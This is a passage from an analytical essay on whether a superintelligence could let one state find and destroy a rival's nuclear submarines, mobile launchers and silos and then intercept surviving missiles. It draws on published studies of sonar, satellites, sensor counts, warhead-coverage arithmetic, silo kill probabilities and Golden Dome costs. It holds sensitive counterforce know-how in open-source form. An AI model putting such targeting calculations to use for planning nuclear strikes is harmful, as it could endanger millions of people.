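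Missile submarines also patrol enormous areas. According to *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025), American ones can use tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean and rely on that space to stay hidden. Russian and Chinese ones probably stay closer to home, in areas of very roughly 3 million square kilometres for each country, where ships, aircraft and shore defences can protect them. Strategists call these areas bastions.

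### Sonar

Passive sonar detects sound without emitting any, so using it doesn't reveal the listener's position. Stefanick cites calculations by Chinese naval researchers of how far away American equipment could detect a submarine in the Miyako Strait, a gap about 250 kilometres wide between Japanese islands. A line of microphones towed behind a ship would detect a slow submarine from 1 to 6 kilometres away, and a long array on the seabed would detect it from 5 to 63 kilometres away. If the submarine sped up, the range would rise to 3 to 49 kilometres for the towed line and 50 to 90 for the seabed array. A missile submarine can usually go slowly because it doesn't have to reach a particular place. Quiet submarines are so hard to hear that in 2009 a British and a French one, both carrying nuclear missiles, collided in the Atlantic.

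Passive sonar gives the direction of a sound but at best a rough estimate of its distance. A pursuer has to work out the distance by changing course and taking new bearings, which is much easier if it can move faster than its target without making more noise.

Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and listens for the echo, so it can find even a silent submarine. Pimpale puts the range of powerful low-frequency sonar at around 50 to 100 kilometres, though the exact figures are secret. At a higher frequency in the shallow Yellow Sea, the range may be only 3.5 to 5 kilometres. The submarine can hear the pulse from much further away than the searcher can hear the echo, so it has time to leave. Coatings on the hull also absorb some of the sound.

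### Magnets, wakes and lasers

A submarine's steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, but ordinary instruments can detect this only from about a kilometre away. Chinese researchers have reportedly built a more sensitive one that could work at 6 kilometres. Further progress will be hard, because the distortion weakens with the cube of the distance. Coy (2025) explains in *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare* that a tenfold gain in sensitivity only slightly more than doubles the range. By the same rule, extending the range from 1 kilometre to 20 would take an instrument 8,000 times as sensitive. Such an instrument would also pick up more natural magnetic noise, and decoys with a similar magnetic signature could cause false detections.

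Satellites could look for a submarine's wake instead. Water stirred up by a submarine sometimes disturbs the surface, which synthetic aperture radar can image at night and through cloud by combining many echoes into a detailed picture. In Chinese simulations that Stefanick quotes, the chance of detection fell sharply when the submarine was slow or deep, or when winds were strong. He found no public evidence that radar satellites could reliably search the open ocean for missile submarines. A defender could also jam the radar or send it false echoes, although making convincing ones requires knowing precisely where the satellite is.

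Laser sounding, or lidar, measures light reflected from objects below the surface, so it can find a submarine that isn't moving. Pimpale puts its depth limit at 200 metres and says China is working to reach 500. Published accounts give the same 200-metre limit for a US Navy helicopter-borne laser, and a satellite would be hundreds of kilometres further from the water. Laser light can't get through cloud, which covers the Taiwan Strait 50 to nearly 80 per cent of the time. The submarine can also dive below the laser's range, except in places like the Yellow Sea, which is at most 140 metres deep. There, silt would help hide it.

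Stefanick estimated how much power a laser satellite would need. The satellite moves at about 7 kilometres a second, so to hit a submarine 10 metres across with three pulses, it must fire some 2,000 pulses a second. At one joule per pulse, which is about the minimum in one published model, that takes 2 kilowatts of laser light. That covers a single line across the sea. Scanning a strip 10 kilometres wide, in lines 10 metres apart, would take a thousand times as much, or 2 megawatts, which is many times what the International Space Station's solar panels produce. An attacker could share the work among many satellites, and a superintelligence might design a much better detector. But any object of about the same width would still produce an echo, and a fairly weak light on the surface, pointing upwards, could blind or deceive the satellite.

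Pimpale's most speculative proposal is to detect the neutrinos that a submarine's reactor emits. These particles pass through almost anything, including hulls and detectors, so they are hard to catch. A recent experiment caught some with a target of only 3 kilograms, but the detector was about 20 metres from a power station's reactor. At 20 kilometres, a million times fewer neutrinos from the same reactor would reach the detector. Pimpale hopes that a quantum effect could make detectors far more sensitive, but he says nobody knows whether this is physically possible.

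### How many sensors would it take?

Suppose that a sensor detects every submarine within r kilometres and never raises a false alarm. If an attacker places sensors on a square grid without gaps, neighbouring ones can be at most r√2 apart, so each covers a square of 2r² square kilometres. The number of sensors for a patrol area A is therefore

N = A/(2r²)

| Detection range | 10 million km² of open ocean | 3 million km² of protected waters |
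|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 5,000,000 | 1,500,000 |
| 5 km | 200,000 | 60,000 |
| 10 km | 50,000 | 15,000 |
| 20 km | 12,500 | 3,750 |
| 40 km | 3,125 | about 940 |

Each doubling of a sensor's range cuts the number of sensors needed to a quarter. If AI made each sensor ten times cheaper, the same budget would cover as much ocean as if the range had roughly tripled. But even with Coy's tenfold gain in sensitivity, it would still take more than a million magnetic sensors to cover the open ocean.

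Underwater drones could follow submarines instead of waiting for them to pass. A Chinese study estimated that an improved power system would let a large American drone travel about 2,780 kilometres at 9.3 kilometres an hour, which would take a little over 12 days. Patrols last much longer, so drones would have to hand over the pursuit to one another at places nobody could predict. Stefanick assumes that the drones can signal to one another over 10 kilometres, and calculates that the attacker would need about 100,000 of them spread over 10 million square kilometres, plus many more in transit or under repair. Better detectors would not reduce this number, because it depends on how far the drones can communicate. He considers 10 kilometres generous, since a signal that carries so far would probably alert the submarine. Pimpale suggests that small nuclear reactors would give the drones more endurance,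 but Stefanick thinks that quiet reactors would make a drone nearly as expensive as a crewed submarine.

A smaller force could search the area slowly, bit by bit. In Stefanick's example, ten American attack submarines hunt for five missile submarines in 3 million square kilometres. Each hunter moves at 10 kilometres an hour and detects everything within 10 kilometres on either side, so it sweeps 200 square kilometres an hour. The ten would need 63 days to cover the area once, which would be enough if the missile submarines stayed still. If they moved about at random, the hunters would need about 180 days for a 95 per cent chance of finding each one, because a submarine can move into water that the hunters have already searched.

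These figures favour the attacker because they assume that the hunters know which part of the sea each target is in, never chase a false signal and meet no opposition. In a real bastion, the defender would also be searching for the hunters. If its seabed sensors found intruders three times as quickly as the intruders found their targets, the defender would find its opponent first in three cases out of four.

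### How the United States did it in the Cold War

In 1969 the American submarine *Lapon* followed a Soviet missile submarine for 47 days, as part of a long and largely secret tracking effort. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) concludes that second-strike forces were "far more vulnerable than most analysts are willing to credit". Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, said of the Soviet missile submarines that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were".

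Several advantages made this possible. Early Soviet missiles had short ranges, so the submarines had to cross the Atlantic to reach their targets, passing through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The Americans had laid microphones there as part of a network called SOSUS. In deep water, layers of different temperature and density trap sound and can carry it for hundreds of kilometres. The network gave a submarine's rough position, and aircraft or attack submarines then narrowed it down. Later, ships towed arrays of microphones through areas the fixed network did not cover, and American intelligence tapped Soviet undersea cables.

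The Soviet submarines were also noisy, and their crews did not realise how often the Americans were following them. *Shadowing Soviet subs during the cold war*, a blog post quoting a history of these operations, lists both as conditions for the strategy's success, along with patrols in the open sea. The Soviet Union removed all three conditions. It learned about the American operations partly from John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist who spied for it, and it built quieter submarines. Longer-range missiles then allowed the submarines to stay in the bastions, where the water was often too shallow for sound to travel as far as in the open sea. The United States kept hunting there, apparently with some success, but its fleet of attack submarines shrank from 96 in 1985 to 50 by 2022.

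Much of the evidence remains secret. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, admired Long and Green's research but expected critics to object to how often they wrote "likely" or "could have". Their history is still the best evidence on submarines for the overwhelming-power view. A country with better technology tracked much of a rival's supposedly undetectable fleet, and for years the rival did not know how well the tracking worked. But the tracking required a worldwide network of equipment that took decades to build, and the country never had to find out whether it could sink all the submarines at once.

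### What could AI add?

Finding submarines is partly a software problem. Sidharth Kaushal, a naval expert at the Royal United Services Institute in London, says in the institute's *Transparent Sea* (2024) that submarine hunters already have plenty of good sensors but lack a way to sort through more and messier data than people can handle. AI could pick out a faint mechanical hum from the noise of a shipping lane, combine weak clues from different instruments, and steer a drone that is out of contact with its base. An attacker could install such software on existing equipment fairly quickly.

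False alarms limit how much this can achieve. A large network may make a million decisions an hour about whether a sound is a submarine. If only one decision in 100,000 is a false alarm, the network will still report 240 nonexistent submarines a day, perhaps alongside five real ones. A less sensitive network would raise fewer false alarms but miss more real submarines. A better algorithm can improve this trade-off only as far as the recordings allow. Beyond that, the attacker needs better sensors, or more of them closer to the target. Stefanick points out that above a certain density of false alarms, a tracking program can fail even with unlimited computing power.

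*Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (Sanchez, 2026) reviewed quantum sensors, AI, satellites and advanced sonar, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar would improve detection. Sanchez expects the gain to be gradual and considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. Stefanick likewise expects these submarines to remain reliable second-strike forces "over the next 20 years and beyond".

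*Transparent Oceans?* (2020), an Australian National University study, concluded that the oceans would probably become transparent by the 2050s and that navies might be unable to prevent it. This does not necessarily conflict with Stefanick's forecast, which covers the 20 years to 2045. David Stupples of City St George's, a London university, disagrees with Stefanick. He thinks the oceans could become transparent in the 2030s, with AI combining data from ships, aircraft and drones.

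Pimpale makes the most detailed case for a rapid change. In his scenario, radar and laser satellites search the oceans for submarines, and underwater drones then track the ones they find. He estimates that a country with a large enough lead in AI could build the system in two to four years, with the satellites taking longest, while its rival would need at least five to seven years to build a new kind of submarine, even with advanced AI. He adds that the attacker could wait for clear skies, and that missile defences might intercept the missiles from a submarine or two that it missed.

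Like the sceptics, Pimpale doubts that better sonar processing alone would take away the submarines' advantage, and he admits that none of his methods would be decisive by itself. His case therefore depends on satellites, where the published evidence is weakest. A rival can also order its existing submarines to go slower and deeper within hours, without waiting for new ones.

Stefanick's forecast has a weakness too, because it assumes that the great powers will improve their technology at about the same rate. One of his two main arguments is that each will find it easier to use new sensors near its own coast than near its enemy's. Both the assumption and this argument could fail if only one side had a superintelligence. His other argument, that the sea is noisy and defenders can make it noisier, would still hold. To overcome the noise, the leading side would need a signal that carries much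 further than any in the published literature, or vast numbers of sensors close to the submarines.

### Decoys and cut cables

A defender can make a simple acoustic decoy by playing a recording of a real submarine on a loop. Shallow water helps, because it filters out some of the high frequencies that would distinguish the copy from the original. Russia has announced a more elaborate decoy called Surrogat, an underwater drone with an advertised range of 1,400 kilometres. It is designed to imitate a submarine and lay a false trail, though nobody outside Russia can confirm that it works. Each decoy slows the attacker's search, and the longer a hunter stays in a bastion, the more likely the defender is to find it.

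A submarine crew that suspects it is being followed can also lead the pursuer past friendly microphones, which Cold War analysts called "delousing". Minefields and air patrols make the bastions still more dangerous for attackers. Even new technology may help the defence more there, because attack submarines in shallow water often have to move quickly, so radar is more likely to detect their wakes than those of the slow submarines they are hunting.

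A large detection network would also be vulnerable to sabotage. In 2021, somebody cut the cables of a Norwegian undersea surveillance system. An attacker could replace damaged equipment, but a defender that saw 50,000 sensors going into the water would have good reason to start removing them and to send more submarines to sea.

### Some fleets are easier to find

Cote (2019) argues that how well submarines can hide depends on whose they are, who is hunting them and where. American submarines are probably the quietest and have the most room to hide, so China would have to search almost the whole world to find them. The United States already knows roughly where to look for Chinese submarines, which are probably noisier, but it would have to search defended waters. A retired American naval intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that the United States could not be confident of finding Chinese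 submarines in a crisis. Russian submarines can also shelter under Arctic ice, where neither radar nor lasers can detect them from space.

Britain usually has one missile submarine at sea, and it sails from a single base in Scotland. An attacker that followed it out of port would not have to search the ocean. The attacker might try to attach a tracking beacon to the hull, but the Royal Navy could also pick up a signal strong enough to reach the attacker. Defenders have the advantage so close to home because they can inspect the hull, watch the seabed and check for pursuers. The Soviet navy could do most of this too, yet American submarines followed its boats for years.

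## Could it find and destroy every mobile launcher and silo?

Missiles on land are harder to hide than missiles on submarines. Satellites can photograph any part of Russia or China, and a mobile launcher is a very large truck. Its crew has to move it before an attacker can aim at it, and hide it between moves. An attacker already knows where the silos are, but has to land a warhead close enough to destroy each missile before it launches.

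### Launchers on the move

A surprise attack might not involve tracking launchers. In his longer essay on counterforce, Pimpale writes that Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrison at known addresses during peacetime and send them out when they raise their alert level, so he thinks a strike "out of the blue" is the most feasible kind. A government that feared such a strike could keep some launchers on patrol all the time, as it does with submarines, though this would wear out vehicles and crews.

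Once mobile launchers have left their bases, the side hiding them has historically had the advantage. As Lalwani told 80,000 Hours, crews can park under netting or bridges, or in tunnels. They can drive in short bursts, at night or under cloud. The attacker has to find every launcher, deep inside enemy territory, within minutes or hours.

AI could plausibly help find mobile launchers. Winter-Levy says the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can digest. China parades its launchers through Beijing, which provides plenty of pictures for training an AI to recognise them. Such an AI might find launchers in old images that nobody had examined, and learn which hiding places their crews prefer. It would need no new satellites, so a rival might not know anything had changed. Even before the recent advances in AI, FPRI's *The Hunt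 for Mobile Missiles* (2020) argued that technology was giving the United States and others a growing ability to attack nuclear forces "even though they are mobile".

### How far a launcher can get

Suppose a satellite photographs a launcher and then loses sight of it. If the launcher can drive at speed v in any direction, then after time t it must be somewhere in a circle with this area:

A = π(vt)²

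Most unclassified models assume the attacker then bombards the whole area with nuclear warheads. The table assumes, for illustration, that one warhead would wreck any launcher within 5 kilometres. The last column is a minimum, because small circles can't cover a large one without overlapping.

| Time since last sighting | Search area at 60 km/h | Warheads needed per launcher |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 79 km² | 1 |
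| 10 minutes | 314 km² | 4 |
| 15 minutes | 707 km² | 9 |
| 30 minutes | 2,827 km² | 36 |
| 60 minutes | 11,310 km² | 144 |

An attacker would need at least 3,600 warheads, about twice as many as the United States has deployed, to destroy 100 mobile launchers that it last saw half an hour ago. If it had seen them ten minutes ago, 400 would be enough.

A mobile launcher can keep moving while the attacker's missile is in flight. A land-based missile can take nearly 30 minutes to arrive, so even if the attacker knew exactly where the launcher was when it fired, the search area would grow to more than 2,000 square kilometres. The attacker could shorten the flight by firing from closer range. Pimpale estimates that a submarine's missile on a low path could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes. The attacker could also track the launcher and correct the weapon's aim in flight, if it had sensors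 overhead the whole time and a weapon that could change course.

This arithmetic shows that AI would help most by removing the wait for image analysis. Suppose an image waits two hours for an analyst and the missile then takes 30 minutes to arrive. After two and a half hours, the launcher could be anywhere in about 70,700 square kilometres. An AI that analysed the image immediately would reduce this to 2,827, or one twenty-fifth. A far more intelligent AI could not repeat this reduction, because the wait would already be gone. The attacker would still be limited by the missile's flight time and by the revisit time, the interval between a sensor's images of the same place.

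The circle exaggerates the crew's freedom, since a loaded launcher can weigh 100 tonnes and many bridges and fields won't bear it. On a single road without junctions, half an hour's driving would put it somewhere on a 60-kilometre stretch, which six warheads could cover instead of 36. On a grid of straight roads, it could reach a diamond-shaped area of 2(vt)², or 1,800 square kilometres. Mountains and rivers would rule out more. A superintelligence could probably work out which bridges are strong enough and which sheds are long enough better than any analyst. It might also track the launcher between satellite passes by breaking into roadside cameras or following the crew's telephones. But roads pass through forests and tunnels, and an attacker that watched a truck enter a tunnel might not know when it would come out, or whether the next truck to emerge was the same one.

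### MacDonald's satellites and the cheap ways to defeat them

The most detailed estimate of what it would take to track mobile launchers comes from *Hide and Seek*, the 2021 MIT doctoral thesis of Thomas MacDonald, a nuclear engineer who has worked at the Carnegie Endowment. MacDonald designed several constellations of radar satellites and ran simulations with random variations to find out how well each would detect launchers. He then modelled how uncertain the attacker would be about each launcher's position, and how many warheads it would take to cover the places it might be. Finally, he tested the system in hypothetical attacks on an equal opponent and a weaker one, using real nuclear forces as a guide.

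Tracking would require at least 50 satellites, depending on the conditions, and the whole system would cost a few hundred billion dollars. MacDonald still thought the system was unlikely to threaten mobile missiles, because defenders could defeat it with countermeasures that were cheap or already available.

The price is the part of this result most likely to go out of date. If AI made military hardware ten times cheaper, as Pimpale expects, a $300 billion system would cost $30 billion, which a superpower could easily afford. Lower prices would also let the attacker buy more satellites, which would shorten the revisit time. Trimble's *Bistatic Radar Opens New Path To Space-Based Target Tracking* describes a classified American prototype satellite already meant to track moving targets on land and at sea.

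The countermeasures are a bigger obstacle, since they would work against cheap and expensive satellites alike. Some exploit the way radar works. A research proposal, the Stanton Foundation's *2021 Nuclear Security Grant Proposal Example* (2021), explains that space radar has three modes, each with its own limitations. One detects only moving targets, so a launcher can evade it by stopping. Another has a limited field of view, so the attacker must already know roughly where to point it. A crew that drives in short bursts forces the attacker to keep switching between modes, and the attacker may lose the launcher at each switch.

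In a later talk, *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, MacDonald (2023) said that other scholars had greatly underestimated the difficulty because they implicitly assumed that crews would operate their launchers badly. His analysis combined several kinds of sensor, and he concluded that simple changes in how crews operate could easily make the launchers survivable today. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours about some of the options in a more recent paper by MacDonald. Defenders could hang netting over roads, build decoys that look and behave like launchers, or, in a crisis, attack the satellites. Attacking satellites would be very provocative in peacetime but less so in a war that had already begun.

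The table gives a rough idea of how much each measure would help. Four convincing decoys for every launcher would multiply the number of targets by five, so the ten-minute case would require 2,000 warheads instead of 400. Blinding the satellites for an hour would raise the minimum to 144 warheads per launcher. Winter-Levy adds that launchers could drive faster. Doubling their speed would quadruple the search area, as doubling the time would, but it would also cause more accidents with nuclear missiles on board.

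MacDonald's conclusions cover the present and the near future, and he did not try to model a superintelligence. An AI might learn to recognise decoys that are too light, give off the wrong heat or never stop for fuel. The defender would then have to imitate a real launcher's weight, heat and fuel stops too, and each improvement would make the decoys more expensive. But the defender can test its decoys against its own sensors as often as it likes, while the attacker may not discover that it is relying on the wrong clue until it strikes.

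An attacker with enough warheads can also make up for poor tracking. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, doubted that a proposed American radar system could follow China's DF-31 launchers persistently if China took countermeasures, but concluded that their survival was "not guaranteed" because the American arsenal was so large. China had very few of these launchers then. It has many more now, and the American arsenal has shrunk.

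In past wars, the side hiding its weapons has mostly had the advantage. In 1991 the coalition that easily defeated Iraq on the ground diverted a significant share of its air missions to hunting Scud missiles, but post-war analysis found little or no success against the mobile launchers. Sensors have improved enormously since then, but decoys still work. Stars and Stripes (2026) reports that Ukrainian air defenders recently used them to deceive Russian forces, and that a Modern War Institute report suggests using similar decoys to protect American air defences from Iran.

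American planners are less confident about their own launchers. Wermeling (2026) writes in *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific* that Chinese surveillance puts in doubt whether new army and marine missile units could survive. But those units might have to operate from small islands with few roads, while Russia's launchers can move around much of a continent.

### How accurate is accurate enough?

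A silo can withstand a nearby nuclear explosion but not a very close one. The lethal radius, r, is the greatest distance at which a particular warhead would still destroy it. The median miss distance, m, is the distance within which half of the warheads land. If the misses scatter equally in all directions and follow the usual bell curve, the chance that a warhead lands close enough is

P = 1 − 0.5^((r/m)²)

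When m equals r, this gives 50 per cent, as the definition of a median requires. The result must be multiplied by the missile's reliability, the chance that it launches, flies properly and delivers a warhead that explodes. The table uses 90 per cent. The last column is also calculated as if two warheads aimed at the same silo succeed or fail independently.

| Median miss distance | Chance of landing close enough | One warhead, 90% reliable | Two warheads, 90% reliable |
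|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the lethal radius | 16% | 14% | 27% |
| Equal to it | 50% | 45% | 70% |
| Half of it | 94% | 84% | 98% |
| A quarter of it | almost 100% | 90% | 99% |

A warhead whose typical miss distance equals its lethal radius has a 50 per cent chance of destroying its target. Halving the miss distance raises that chance to 94 per cent, but halving it again adds only six percentage points. After that, reliability matters more than accuracy.

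If an attacker fired two warheads at each of the 400 American silos that hold missiles, with a median miss of half the lethal radius, about ten silos would survive on average. Halving the miss distance would reduce that to four. If these more accurate missiles were also 99 per cent reliable, the average would fall to 0.04, or less than one surviving silo in twenty such attacks.

A superintelligence might design a missile that dependable, but the attacker would also have to know that it was. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in a hundred would fail, the attacker would need about 300 test flights in a row without a failure, and rivals would see the launches. Ground tests could replace some flights but might miss faults that appear only in flight. Missiles of the same design can share a hidden fault, so a second warhead aimed at the same target may fail for the same reason as the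 first. Even if both work, the first explosion can destroy or deflect the second warhead, which planners call fratricide.

Pimpale describes a secret American study from 1983 which found that, under generous assumptions, the accurate new MX missile might be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. At the 98 per cent success rate in the table's third row, about 34 silos would have survived, and many Soviet missiles carried several warheads.

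### Smaller warheads and fewer deaths

Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, made the best-known case that technology is making it harder for states to hide and protect their arsenals. They support it with models of possible attacks and evidence about weapons and sensors, and they urge the United States to improve its counterforce weapons and avoid reducing its arsenal. In a conference talk with the same title, Lieber explained that states have relied on hardening and concealment since the beginning of the nuclear age. Accurate weapons make hardening less effective, and better remote sensing makes concealment more difficult. Neither trend depends on superintelligence, which would presumably speed up both.

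Accuracy also affects how many people would die. During the Cold War, missiles often carried warheads of hundreds of kilotons to make up for poor accuracy, and fallout from an attack on silos could have killed millions. Pimpale, drawing on Lieber and Press, writes that future improvements could reduce the average miss to a few metres. An attacker could then use very small warheads that produced little or no fallout, and the death toll might be in the tens of thousands.

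The distance at which a blast reaches a given strength grows roughly with the cube root of the explosive yield. A warhead that lands ten times closer can therefore do the same damage to its target with a thousandth of the yield, or 0.3 kilotons instead of 300. Pimpale thinks that a lower death toll from smaller yields would weaken the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

The low estimate applies only to targets whose exact position the attacker knows. By the same cube-root rule, a warhead with a thousandth of the yield would wreck launchers within a tenth of the distance, which is a hundredth of the area. In the ten-minute case, the attacker would therefore need at least 400 small warheads for each launcher instead of four large ones. If the launchers had left their garrisons, the attacker would have to track them almost continuously or use large warheads and cause mass casualties. The estimate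 also excludes deaths from retaliation.

Lieber and Press have since debated their article with two critics in *New Era or New Error?* (Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues, 2019). MacDonald's complaint that scholars assume mobile launchers are badly run is relevant to Lieber and Press's argument about concealment. Their argument about accuracy is harder to answer because a silo can't move to avoid an attack.

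A defender can still make silos harder to destroy. If hardening halves the distance at which a warhead can destroy a silo, it offsets a halving of the miss distance, and a 94 per cent chance of destroying the silo falls back to 50. DSIAC's *The MX/Peacekeeper and SICBM* describes how the US Defense Nuclear Agency developed "superhard" silos and tested the survivability of a small missile on hardened mobile launchers. Hardening helps launchers too, because if a launcher can survive a blast at half the distance, the attacker needs four times as many warheads to cover the same area. But hardening would do little for a silo if warheads landed within a few metres, because the silo would be inside the crater.

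The defender can also build more silos than it has missiles. In 1979 the Carter administration planned to shuffle 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters, so that the Soviet Union would have had to attack 23 shelters for every missile. As with mobile launchers, accurate warheads would have been wasted unless the attacker knew where the missiles were. The Reagan administration dropped the plan, partly because people in Nevada and Utah did not want the shelters.

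Destroying a silo doesn't help if the victim has already launched its missile on warning of the attack. Silo-based missiles can launch faster than any others, and Pimpale considers their communications the hardest to disrupt. He estimates that leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess an attack and order a response, so he proposes weapons that arrive in less than ten. To strike that quickly, the attacker would have to put submarines near the enemy's coast or weapons in orbit. China built its largest silo fields deep in its interior, which makes them much harder to reach in that time from the sea.

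## Could it shoot down the missiles that survive?

A country that strikes first must still defend itself against missiles that survive the strike or leave their silos before it lands. Its defenses might have to stop only a few missiles, but even one that got through could destroy a city.

The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) is the most thorough public study of this problem. It assesses whether the United States could stop between one and ten North Korean missiles within the next 15 years. It leaves out Russia and China, which would be harder to defend against because they have many more missiles and better ways to get past defences.

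### Three chances to hit a missile

A long-range missile's flight has three phases, and each gives the defence a different target.

| Phase | Duration | Target | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boost | 3 to 5 minutes | The whole missile, with its engines burning | The interceptor must already be close |
| Midcourse | 20 to 30 minutes | A warhead coasting through space | Decoys follow the same path |
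| Terminal | Less than a minute | A warhead falling through the air | Each battery protects only a small area |

Hitting a missile in its boost phase has advantages, because the exhaust is bright and one hit removes every warhead and decoy on board. But an interceptor based on land, a ship or an aircraft usually has to launch within about 500 kilometres of the intercept point, less than a minute after sensors detect the missile's launch. Such interceptors therefore can't stop most missiles launched from deep inside Russia or China.

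In the terminal phase, air resistance slows light decoys more than the heavy warhead, but this difference reveals the warhead only in the last ten seconds or so. The defence would therefore need fast interceptors near every city to be protected.

The midcourse phase gives the defence the most time, so existing American defences against intercontinental missiles rely on it. Decoys also work best in this phase, because there is no air in space to slow a light object more than a heavy one, and a metal-coated plastic balloon travels alongside a much heavier warhead. Engineers can make a balloon that looks much like the warhead, which is only about a metre long, to radar and infrared sensors. They can also put the warhead inside a balloon, or give every object a different shape and temperature so the defence has no standard pattern to look for. An American interceptor's own sensor detects the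 objects as points of light about a minute before impact and can't distinguish their shapes until the last few seconds.

A state with warheads to spare could also explode one in space to blind the radars. A one-megaton explosion 400 kilometres up would create a region of electrically charged gas more than 400 kilometres across, which would block some of the radars that track warheads.

### Eleven hits in twenty tests

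The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to hit intercontinental warheads in midcourse. The system has destroyed its target in 11 of 20 tests since 1999. If each interceptor had a 55 per cent chance of success and the failures were independent, four fired at one warhead would have a 96 per cent chance of stopping it. Firing four at each of ten warheads would use 40 of the 44 interceptors and leave about a one in three chance that at least one warhead would get through.

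Even this calculation is optimistic. If all four interceptors share a design fault or chase the same decoy, firing more of them doesn't help. The tests were also easier than a real attack. Only two used targets of intercontinental range, and in every successful test the organisers chose a time when the sun lit the target brightly against a dark background. Any decoys they included were much brighter or dimmer than the target, and they programmed the interceptor to recognise the difference.

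The Pentagon is more positive. Its testing office says the system has shown it can defend against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022) reports that the Missile Defense Agency disputed the first version of the physicists' study. The two sides are closest on simple attacks, where the study also says the system may provide some protection.

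Successes against shorter-range weapons are a poor guide to how well defences would stop intercontinental missiles. The 99 per cent interception rate that Aschenbrenner cites for Iran's 2024 attack on Israel includes slow drones and cruise missiles. About half of Iran's 120 or so ballistic missiles failed on their own, and the American Physical Society estimates that the defenders stopped 60 to 80 per cent of the rest. Those missiles travelled at about 3 kilometres a second, while an intercontinental warhead travels at more than 7.

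### Why most orbiting interceptors are in the wrong place

Interceptors on satellites can pass over any country, so they could in principle hit missiles in the boost phase wherever the missiles are launched. But a satellite in low orbit cannot stay above a launch site, because it circles the Earth while the Earth turns beneath it.

In the study's model, an interceptor leaves its satellite 65 seconds after North Korea launches a Hwasong-15, a liquid-fuelled missile. It then has 220 seconds to hit the missile, so it can reach one up to about 1,000 kilometres away. A circle of that radius covers about 0.6 per cent of the Earth's surface, so if interceptors were spread evenly around the globe, about 160 would have to be in orbit for an average of one to be within reach. Keeping at least one within reach at all times would take at least 400, according to the study.

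North Korea's newer Hwasong-18 uses solid fuel and burns for about 170 seconds instead of 289. An interceptor has only about 120 seconds to reach it, so each one can cover roughly half the distance and a quarter of the area, and the defence needs four times as many. If North Korea launches ten missiles at once, the defence needs ten times that number, because each missile needs its own interceptor within reach.

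| Missiles launched together | Interceptors needed if they fire at once | Needed with 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Hwasong-15 | 400 | 500 |
| 10 Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| 1 Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| 10 Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

These figures assume that no interceptor fails and that Alaska and the most northerly American cities are left undefended. Choosing orbits that pass over North Korea more often might cut the numbers by up to half, but that would not work against a submarine that could fire from many places.

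If missiles leave at least 200 seconds apart, other satellites move into position between launches, so the defence can deal with them one at a time. A retaliating state would therefore try to launch its missiles together, and a submarine can fire many in quick succession. If the 20 missiles on an American submarine burned their fuel as quickly as the Hwasong-18, stopping them would, by the same reasoning, require 32,000 interceptors, with no time for anyone to decide whether to use them.

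### Golden Dome

President Trump ordered a national missile shield, now called Golden Dome, in January 2025. *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026), by the non-partisan Congressional Budget Office (CBO), estimates that a system matching his order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Space-based interceptors account for 60 per cent of that, according to CBO's summary. Defense One (2026) reports that the total would fall to $448 billion without them.

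The Golden Dome design has 7,800 interceptor satellites and could engage up to ten intercontinental missiles launched at nearly the same time (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*). Each satellite would cost $22 million and last only five years, because the thin air at 300 to 500 kilometres would drag it down (SpacePolicyOnline, *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*). A large Russian or Chinese attack could still get through the system, which CBO says "would not be an impenetrable shield" (quoted in Federal News Network, *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years*, 2026).

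The government plans to start with something smaller. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, expects to spend about $185 billion by 2035, according to El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028*. In September 2026 he said the first stage, due by 2028, would protect against an attack by a "rogue nation" or a limited strike meant to kill the country's leaders. Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM's JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome* suggests this stage could be little more than the existing interceptors in Alaska with a few additions.

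Guetlein has said CBO did not price "what we're building", and he has told Congress he will not put space-based interceptors into production unless they are affordable. Adevărul's *De ce scutul antirachetă „Golden Dome” al lui Trump*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the Pentagon dropped SpaceX and several other companies from parts of the competition to develop the interceptors after disappointing results in the first round.

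In *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) modelled a range of possible threats and interceptors. They found that a space-based system would need several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors, and that Russia and China could easily develop highly effective countermeasures.

### What could AI improve?

Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that AI could predict a missile's path more accurately, speed up decisions and combine data from several sensors to pick out the warhead. It might also find materials for lighter, more agile interceptors.

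The table shows that eliminating the 30-second wait for a decision could reduce the interceptors needed for ten Hwasong-18s from 36,000 to 16,000. Once that wait is gone, AI can't shorten it further, as with the wait for image analysis in the hunt for mobile launchers. Eliminating it would also require a government to let a machine fire interceptors over foreign territory without human approval. AI might slightly shorten the 45 seconds that the model allows for detecting and tracking a Hwasong-18, but the missile has to be visible before anything can track it.

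Better interceptors could help more, since doubling their reach would cut the number needed to a quarter. But a faster interceptor needs much more fuel, and the American Physical Society found in 2003 that a speed of 4 kilometres a second gave the lightest system overall. A superintelligence could probably improve on that design. But it couldn't make a low satellite hover over one spot or control how long a rival's missile engines burn, and the rival could switch to faster-burning missiles, as North Korea has begun to do.

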